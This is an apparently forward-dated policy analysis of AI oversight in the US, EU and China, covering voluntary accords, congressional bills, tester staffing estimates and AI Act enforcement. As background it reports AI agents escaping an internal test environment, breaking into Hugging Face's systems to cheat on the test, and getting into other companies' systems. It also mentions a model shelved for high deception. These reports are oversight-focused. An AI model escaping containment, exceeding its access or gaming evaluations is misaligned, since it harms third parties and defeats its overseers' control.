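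Mengesha argues that companies prepare too little for such an event because of their economic incentives. A company that prepares bears the whole burden, in staff, delayed launches and lost freedom to improvise, while everyone shares the benefit. Vagueness is also useful to a company, because revealing exactly when it would shut down a model leaves it less room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

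The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to cut off a model's computing power. Drills and real incidents would help improve the scenarios. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computers, and they could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

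Before the Fable case, it would have been easy to write a scenario in which one company finds a way past a competitor's safeguards. In their filings, Amazon would have said whom it would tell, Anthropic how quickly it would respond, and the Commerce Department what evidence it needed before suspending a model. Officials might still have panicked, but Anthropic would not have been arguing about the procedure while facing a 90-minute deadline.

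The evidence for the registry is mostly analogy. Mengesha points to the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report disease outbreaks quickly, and to the common scale for rating nuclear accidents. AI incidents are harder to classify than outbreaks or nuclear accidents. He also cites experiments on climate cooperation, in which people invested much less in avoiding a catastrophe when they were unsure where the danger began. Companies could learn from a registry how others planned to respond, but not where the danger began, so the experiments support only part of the proposal.

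Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file impressive plans they couldn't carry out, and that officials might mistake having plans for being prepared. Regular drills would expose some of these problems. The minimum version needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, someone to review the plans, and regular exercises. The accord's signatories could start on that at one of their meetings, but unless a public body took part, they would again leave the government out.

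### Should the companies police themselves?

Speed is the best argument for self-policing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the accord was "far better than waiting years" for an international agreement. Congress is also slow, while the companies can change their controls the day after they learn of a new danger. The National Law Review argues that detailed government rules could quickly become obsolete, because developers know things about their models that regulators don't.

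There is some evidence that companies will act against their commercial interests. In September OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after the company's own tests showed high levels of deception. The public also knows about many of the summer's escapes because developers disclosed them.

But the same incidents are evidence against relying on the companies, which Sanger notes discovered virtually all of them after the fact. If AI Central is right that every leading developer already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, the accord mostly commits them to controls that had just failed. More of these controls might help if the earlier versions were weak, but the accord lacks the standards needed to correct that weakness.

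A company's leaders can also ignore what their checkers tell them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Another internal team would not have solved this problem, but a board committee might have if the warnings had reached it and its members had been willing to overrule the executives.

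The committee's members may find that difficult. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors. At OpenAI, the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. The dispute shows that independent directors can fail to enforce a decision against a chief executive even when they have the legal power to make it, although it was not about a particular safety test.

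The third argument for the accord is that it prepares the way for a law. Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that state and federal draft laws contain the same two main ideas, internal controls and outside audits. Bills in Congress would make audits compulsory. Companies that have already hired auditors will know what works, and will find it harder to claim that a legal requirement is impossible. But AI Central concludes that if Congress copies the four layers into law, the six signatories will have written rules that they already meet and that smaller competitors would have to spend heavily to follow.

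That risk seems smaller than the risk of never getting a law at all, since Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A US public company that dismisses its financial auditor must tell investors within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. The signatories could give up some of their freedom without waiting for Congress by adopting the same rule for their safety auditors and sending the government a copy of every audit report.

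## United States: bills to fund and empower a federal evaluator

The White House Accord gives the government no role in checking AI developers. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would give it one, but none had passed by early December 2026. The most modest would double the budget of the Commerce Department's testing center, which most of the bills still call CAISI. The most ambitious would put government testers inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a model's release.

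### Twenty, eighty-four or a hundred million dollars

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which would establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year for it, twice what it gets now. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June.

The $20 million is the most the bill could authorise, not an estimate of what the center needs. Transformer reports that a procedural rule stops a bill from authorising more than the limit set by the House Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this money the center could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

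Obernolte thinks the center will eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". According to FedScoop, he proposed an amendment for that amount to reflect the extra work lawmakers expect of the center, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Transformer's sources say he withdrew it because of the spending ceiling, and the two explanations may both be true. The $100 million looks like a rough estimate. Obernolte had already used it in the draft Great American AI Act, which he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released for discussion on 4 June.

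*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress), recommends at least $84 million a year for the center. That would put its funding roughly level with that of Britain's AISI. The paper also recommends expanding the center's role to include advising senior officials directly, writing guidelines for managing very rapid improvements in AI, and helping lead a consortium on technology for verifying what AI developers are doing.

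These bills would only authorise spending on the center. Congress would still have to provide the money each year in a separate spending bill.

### A place in law

H.R. 9363 would stop a president from closing the center without asking Congress, and Bullock thinks the added stability could help it attract talent.

The draft Great American AI Act would probably do less for the center's independence. It reuses an older bipartisan proposal under which the commerce secretary appoints the center's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A secretary who can appoint a director can usually dismiss one too, so a law of this kind wouldn't have protected Collin Burns's job.

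H.R. 9363 would also order a study of whether to move the center from NIST to another Commerce office or make it a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State instead. Commerce exists mainly to promote economic growth, which could conflict with a finding that a profitable American model is dangerous. The Energy Department has national security expertise and already works with AI companies on supercomputing.

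### Who could stop a model?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what must happen before the government can stop a release.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, and gives bigger companies more duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes an emergency power that would let the commerce secretary restrict a model after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional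 order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding that the danger remained.

This power might not have kept Fable online, since a provisional order could have covered the whole 19-day shutdown. But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, would have had to give the reasons in writing and say what Anthropic must do to restore the model. Anthropic could have demanded a quick hearing at which Lutnick had to justify the order, and then gone to court. The July bill also makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. To use export controls again, an official would have to cite another reason, such as use by a foreign military, but that wouldn't be very hard.

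Under the July bill, the new under secretary for AI security could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but would have no stated power to lower it, so only Congress could do that. This is a weakness because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, and a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version barred states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers in the areas it covers, while the revision would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not formally backed the new version.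 Trahan had released only a summary of it by late November, so some of the July details may change.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the government wouldn't need to find an emergency to keep a model unreleased. Schiff argued in October that voluntary restraint is hard to sustain because companies that put safety first risk falling behind their competitors, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

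The SAFE AI Act would do most to close the gap in access. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. This would cover the unreleased models that worried AISI in its November letter to the prime minister. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The center could also limit how fast a company's models improve, or require a specified amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

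Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Maloy wants "an outside set of eyes" on the companies' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Evaluators who spend years inside one company may lose their independence, but the government could move them between companies. The timetable is a bigger problem, because the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

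A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, but the bill would not have covered that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

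### Licensed private verifiers

Under the draft Great American AI Act, the center would license private "independent verification organisations", and each large developer would have to hire one to audit it. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the requirement would apply to companies that have trained a frontier model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The audits would take place twice a year, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. Developers wouldn't have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

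This draft has little chance of passing whole because it would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, which most Democrats wouldn't accept. It was split into 11 bills, and the FRONTIER Act adopted its idea of licensed verifiers.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives the verifiers a stronger role. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a verifier continuously and show it unredacted records whenever it asked. The verifier would assess whether the company had reduced its models' catastrophic risks enough for the benefits to outweigh them. If it found an imminent danger, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The White House Accord has no equivalent referral duty.

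The developer would still choose and pay the verifier. Under the July bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry, which might expose a problem but wouldn't prevent one. A regulator that could withdraw a verifier's licence would have more influence, if it had enough expertise to recognise a bad audit.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that there is not yet a meaningful pool of auditors qualified to act as these verifiers. Governments usually license private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves, as the US government does for the cloud services it buys. Because there are only about five frontier developers, Khan thinks the government might get started faster and stay more independent by doing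 the work itself. She accepts that a mix of government and private assessors could make sense if the number of models grows.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Developers will have to choose auditors before Congress decides on these bills and before anyone has licensed any.

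### OpenAI's blueprint

Khan's commentary examines OpenAI's proposal of the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June. The proposal calls for a permanent, better-funded center with faster hiring. Once the center has enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. The center would recommend changes but could not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If the center missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

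OpenAI would benefit from many of these rules. It would keep the final decision on its own releases, know when each test would end, and face one federal law on frontier safety instead of several state ones. Khan also notes that the center would develop its methods with the companies it measures, which would let them influence what counts as dangerous. But OpenAI was asking for compulsory tests, published findings and liability for severe harm when federal law required none of them.

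A good argument for the deadline is that, without one, officials who disliked a company could block its model by never finishing the test, and no court would have a decision to review. The White House's review of GPT-5.6, a few weeks after the blueprint, had no published end date.

Khan objects that the deadline makes the test weakest when the center is busiest. If the center can't finish the compulsory test in time, the developer can release the model anyway. She proposes a time-limited extension instead of automatic release. I'd also cap the number of extensions, because repeated extensions could otherwise block a release indefinitely.

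 That would still leave the center needing enough people to finish within the longer limit.

### How many testers would keep up?

The average number of evaluations under way is roughly the number of releases per week multiplied by the number of weeks each evaluation takes. As an invented example, suppose there are five developers, and each evaluation takes 30 days (about 4.3 weeks) and occupies eight people full-time.

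If each developer releases a model every eight weeks, the center receives 0.625 models a week, has about 2.7 tests under way at once, and needs 21 testers. If each developer releases four models every seven weeks, the center has about 12 tests under way at once and needs 98 testers.

A center that had hired 21 testers for the slower pace could fully test only about 22% of the models at the faster one. Under OpenAI's rule, the rest could go on sale at the deadline without a finished test. The center could instead test every model, but for less than seven days each rather than 30.

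Even 98 testers wouldn't be enough in practice, because 12 tests is only an average. If releases came at random times, the center would have more than 12 tests to run about 45% of the time. It would need about 144 testers to keep up 95% of the time, and more if companies rushed out models in response to each other.

The table compares some ways to save staff. It assumes each tester costs $500,000 a year, including computing, offices and secure facilities. This figure is also invented.

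| Scenario | Full tests under way | Testers | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow pace, test everything | 2.7 | 21 | $11 million |
| Fast pace, test everything | 12.2 | 98 | $49 million |
| Fast pace, test a random quarter | 3.1 | 24 | $12 million |
| Fast pace, automation halves the staff per test | 12.2 | 49 | $24 million |
| Fast pace, screen everything and fully test the quarter with large capability jumps | 3.1 | 27 | $13 million |

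Random sampling saves the most staff but is poorly suited to catching dangerous models, because any one of them would have a 75% chance of not getting a full test. It does work for checking whether companies report their own results honestly, since a company that repeatedly misreports will probably get caught.

Automation helps run tests and read long records of what a model did. If it also halved the length of each test, the center would need only 24 testers at the fast pace. People would still have to design new tests and make sure the models being tested don't attack anyone outside the test.

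Fully testing only models that make a large jump in capability looks like the best use of staff time. OpenAI's blueprint includes a version of this, with thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation. In the table, two people spend three days screening each release, and a quarter of releases go on to a full test. The center should measure each jump from the last model it fully tested. Otherwise a company could release ten small improvements, each below the threshold, and end up with a much more capable model that nobody had fully tested. A capability screen would also miss a model whose safeguards had become weaker, so the center would need to check safeguards separately.

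On these numbers, $20 million a year would pay for screening and selective testing at the fast pace, with a little left for the center's other work. It wouldn't pay for full tests of everything, but $84 million or $100 million would. Khan expects salaries and classified computing facilities to be the main constraints, because running a finished model costs much less than training one. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, even the billion tokens that one of AISI's network tests can use would cost only $10,000.

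Testing under the SAFE AI Act could take much more staff and money, because the bill also covers internal models. If companies used two internal versions for every model they released, full testing at the fast release pace would take about 294 people and $147 million a year, more than anyone has proposed for the center. During the bill's 18-month wait, the five hypothetical developers would release about 49 models at the slow pace and 223 at the fast one.

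### What can pass

Obernolte said in September that the pieces of the Great American AI Act could be combined into one bill for a House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). None of the bills that had cleared the science committee had reached the House floor by then. Any that fail to pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

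The next Congress will be friendlier to regulation. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants audits and government testing before release. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. If every member voted, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. So far one Republican has put her name to the SAFE AI Act.

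More money for the center faces less resistance, since Trump's own science adviser told Congress that it would help. Congress may therefore fund the center well before giving it any power over releases. That order has some merit, because compulsory testing by an understaffed center would let companies cite an official process that involved little examination. But until Congress granted that power, the center would still depend, like AISI, on what companies chose to provide.

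## European Union: legal powers and a small enforcement team

The European Union already has the kind of law that the US Congress is still debating. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act against model developers, and it can take a model off the European market. But in the first four months, its AI Office is publicly known only to have asked questions, which is the mildest of its powers.

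### What the Commission can now do

The AI Act covers companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year.

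Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A developer's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do so if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, the machines that host it, and every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the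 testers do. Otherwise the developer could learn which questions officials ask and train its next model to pass.

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer comply with the act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although the act calls these requests, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. If a developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

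In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence of a breach of the act. This is a stricter test than American officials faced in the Fable case, where they did not have to allege that Anthropic had broken any rule.

Under Article 101, a company can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare. The same limit applies to every breach, including withholding information or access, though Lawfare gives a lower limit of 1% for that. A developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

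None of the four articles lets officials enter a developer's offices or interview its staff about a model. According to Mondaq, officials do have those powers over certain AI systems, including ones that a developer has built on its own model. The AI Office could perhaps learn about a model by inspecting a chatbot built on it, though the company would probably contest questions that went too far beyond the chatbot.

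### A code that companies helped to write

The act's duties are broad, so a developer that has to "mitigate" systemic risks still needs to know which risks to look for and how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice is meant to answer such questions. Work on it began on 30 September 2024, when the AI Office brought together nearly 1,000 participants online, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. They included model developers, other companies, academics and civil society groups. Independent experts chosen by the Commission wrote the drafts, took comments on each, and finished in July 2025.

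The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it writes a framework stating which risks it will test for, what level of risk it would not accept, and what it would do if it reached that level. It tests each model, normally with help from outside evaluators, and sends the AI Office a report. It must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach.

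Another commitment is to assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The company must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The arrangement resembles the layers of the White House Accord, except that the company must describe it in a document that a regulator can demand.

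Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta didn't sign any of it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in its own way that it does. Lawfare reports that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more, and that other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

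The rewards for joining the code are modest, but the law is compulsory whether or not a company joins. A company therefore gains much less freedom by staying out of the code than by staying out of the White House Accord, which is not backed by law.

### Did the companies have too much influence?

In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the large developers had privileged access to the drafting. The developers had their own workshops with the experts who led it, while most other participants had fewer chances to be heard.

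The usual reply is that the drafters needed the companies' knowledge. In 2024 very few people outside those companies had tested or secured a frontier model. Someone without that experience can easily write a rule that is impossible to follow, or one that companies can meet without making anything safer.

This is a good reason to question the companies closely, but it doesn't justify giving other participants less opportunity to see and dispute the companies' answers. An academic who evaluates models might have known that a test the companies called impractical was already in use elsewhere.

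But the workshops may have mattered less than the need for signatures. A code that no major developer signed would have been close to useless, so the drafters had to stay within what the companies would accept. The code is still far from what the companies would have written themselves, since it includes outside evaluation and deadlines for reporting incidents, and Meta refused to sign it.

The Commission also has some control over what the code means in practice. Its report on risk responsibilities, published in October 2026, includes a detailed checklist and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. The report interprets the code without changing it, so companies could disagree with the interpretation. But a developer that ignored the checklist would need a good explanation if the AI Office asked how it had met the commitment.

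### How many people enforce the rules?

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from about 35 to 145, mainly because they cover different groups. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. Other published counts of the safety team are close to 38. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

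Pour Demain's target of at least 160 people by 2030 covers all supervision of general-purpose models, so the fairest comparison is with the office's safety and compliance teams combined. They have 72 people, a little under half the target. The safety team alone has less than a quarter of the target.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office in the 2027 budget. If the budget passes and all 38 posts go to these two teams, they will have 110 people and still be 50 short.

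Recent changes to the act have also added to the AI Office's work by making it the sole supervisor of AI systems that developers build on their own models, and of those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The office also has to check copyright policies and defend fines in court, which AISI doesn't have to do, even though AISI has a larger technical staff.

The office can't easily recruit the specialists it lacks. The Commission pays its staff on fixed EU scales, well below what AI companies pay experienced researchers, and can offer many specialists only temporary contracts. It also normally hires only EU citizens, which excludes most of the British and American experts who have worked on frontier models.

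### Borrowed experts

The Scientific Panel avoids some of these limits. In June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to it for renewable two-year terms. Most are academics, and no more than three come from any one country. They include people the AI Office would struggle to employ, such as the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work at OpenAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, according to the European Commission.

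Besides advising, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, which allows the office to evaluate the model without first finding the developer's documents inadequate. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its own work. But most panel members have other jobs, so they are better at advising the office on what to look for than at doing weeks of investigation themselves. Companies have seats on a separate Advisory Forum, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*.

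The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For hands-on work, the Commission has hired several outside specialists, including the evaluation non-profit METR, to help it spot signs that a model might evade human control (The Irish Times, 2026).

Independence is harder to secure with contractors. Before it appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider whether the expert has shared owners, managers, staff or money with any developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in the past 12 months. The developer can also object. Recent work for a developer doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would make the system hard to run because it would exclude many of the people who know the models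 best. METR, for example, had audited several of the summer's incidents at AI companies. But a loose rule could let a company's regular evaluator judge that company for the Commission.

The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission said it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this but gave no details. Until the environments are ready, it may have the right to a model's weights but nowhere safe to store them.

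### The first requests

Before August, the EU depended on the companies' goodwill. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. By then the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos but still had no access to it, while AISI had already tested it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

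The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on 26 August.

One set of safety questions covered how companies protect their models, use outside evaluators, and monitor models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. This suggests that the promise of lighter treatment for cooperative companies has some effect in practice.

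On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the recipients of the requests included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. Neither Britain's AISI nor the American testing center can legally require a Chinese developer to answer questions.

In November, Virkkunen described investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as a possible next step, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), although some reports in October had said the AI Office was already investigating them. The companies had answered the first questions, and the office was still analysing their replies. By early December, the Commission had announced no fines and no compulsory model evaluations.

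SaferAI and other groups had urged the AI Office to move quickly. Touzet expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years" and wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. But the Commission normally starts with questions. When it began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened formal proceedings against X within months, but Lawfare notes that the early cases produced no fines in the first year.

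American pressure could make the AI Office more cautious. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". There is no public evidence that this has affected the AI Office. But almost every company the office most needs to supervise is American, so any large fine is likely to bring a similar threat.

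### Who knew about Hugging Face?

The intrusion at Hugging Face is a good test of whether legal powers help regulators learn about incidents in time. In July 2026, two OpenAI models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet during an internal test. They then broke into Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the test, according to Stan. ECO reports that more than 700 autonomous agents took part.

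OpenAI disclosed the intrusion about 11 days before the AI Office gained its powers, but the duty to report serious incidents had already applied for almost a year. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, said at the time that Article 55 of the act required OpenAI to report the intrusion, according to *EU-Abgeordnete fordern mehr Unabhängigkeit nach KI-Hack*.

A lead legislator on the AI Act said that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. But Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told them privately before going public, and so had Anthropic, whose models had got into three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The legislator and the officials could both be honest if the Commission knew but had not told Parliament.

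The officials' account is more direct evidence of what the Commission knew, but it leaves out how long before publication the companies called and how much they revealed. The account would still be accurate if a company had called only an hour before publishing its blog post, when the warning would be of little use. Without knowing when OpenAI discovered the break-in, outsiders also can't tell whether it met the code's five-day deadline.

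By November the AI Office still lacked complete information about incidents. Virkkunen told ECO that companies did report incidents, but that Brussels had learned of some from the press. She also said that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Because companies can't report what they don't know, a legal duty to report can't give the Office complete information.

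On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, some of them from the Scientific Panel. It asked about every case in which a model had escaped its controls, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. These obvious questions came more than three months after OpenAI's announcement. The office's small staff may explain part of the delay, since it was also handling more than 30 other companies' requests. The panel first discussed the incidents at a special meeting on 9 October.

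Even late questions have some value, because a company can now be fined up to 3% of its turnover for a false or incomplete answer. Before August, it could leave an embarrassing incident out of its account at little legal risk. An employee who knows that an answer is false or incomplete can also report it through the AI Office's new whistleblower tool.

The companies may be able to challenge the questions themselves. Lawyers dispute how far the act reaches (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), and the dispute concerns tests done before a model's release (Stegmüller, *Hugging-Face-Hack*). The act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and a company could argue that a model still in testing isn't on any market. The Commission could reply that the duty to manage a model's risks makes little sense if it starts only on the day of release. If the companies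 won, the AI Office would have strong powers over released models but very weak ones over the internal models that worried AISI in November. It might also have no power over a model that a developer keeps out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

Herbosch (2026), a member of the Scientific Panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the act but that future ones may not be. The act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as injury to people, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident in which an agent escaped, looked around another company's network and left might not meet the definition, although a regulator could learn almost as much about the developer's controls from it as from one that did.

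The AI Office is looking at a way to learn of such cases without waiting for a report. It will hold a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Embedded evaluation resembles Accenture's planned work inside Anthropic. An evaluator inside OpenAI in July might have noticed that the test environment was weak, or seen the agents leave it.

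The office has asked experts how evaluators should qualify, what they may publish, how long a company can delay publication, and who settles a dispute over access. It will also need to find the evaluators. Placing two of its own staff in each of five companies would take 10 of the 38 people on its safety team.

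## China: safety coordination under a state that directs its industry

In China, a company has to complete a government filing before it offers the public a generative AI service, so officials act earlier than the European Commission does when it makes a developer withdraw a model already on sale. But Chinese officials mainly use the filing to check whether a model produces content that the state forbids. Most Chinese work on the risks of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control happens in laboratories and standards committees that have no known power to stop a release.

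### How a chatbot gets through filing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, requires a filing for any generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as a general chatbot easily could. A Shanghai company launching a chatbot built on its own model would make two filings, one for the algorithm with the CAC's central office and one for the service with a provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*).

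The company also has to assess the model's safety, mainly against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but it is meant to support filing, so a company has good reason to meet it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the requirements in detail.

A company must sample each website or dataset before and after collecting training data from it, and cannot use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must then filter all the collected data. During training, it must treat safe output as one of the main measures of quality and regularly check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behavior.

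In a sample of the finished model's answers, at least 90% must be free of 31 listed risks. The model must also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that try to elicit illegal content. It must answer all others, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

The standard includes test methods that companies, regulators and outside evaluators can use. Officials could repeat a company's tests, but the CAC's public notices don't show how often they do, or how any model scored.

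Filing typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*. The company can then launch, but must display the model's name and filing number. Another company that builds an app on the same model only has to register the app with a local office. By the end of October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, they had filed 748 services, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

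In September and October alone, 133 services completed the process, more than two a day. If each had received a 30-day test from eight people, as in the invented American example, the CAC would have needed over 500 testers. Most of these services are far from the frontier and don't need such a test, but a system that handles this many has to rely on standard checks that take little staff time.

### What the filing test leaves out

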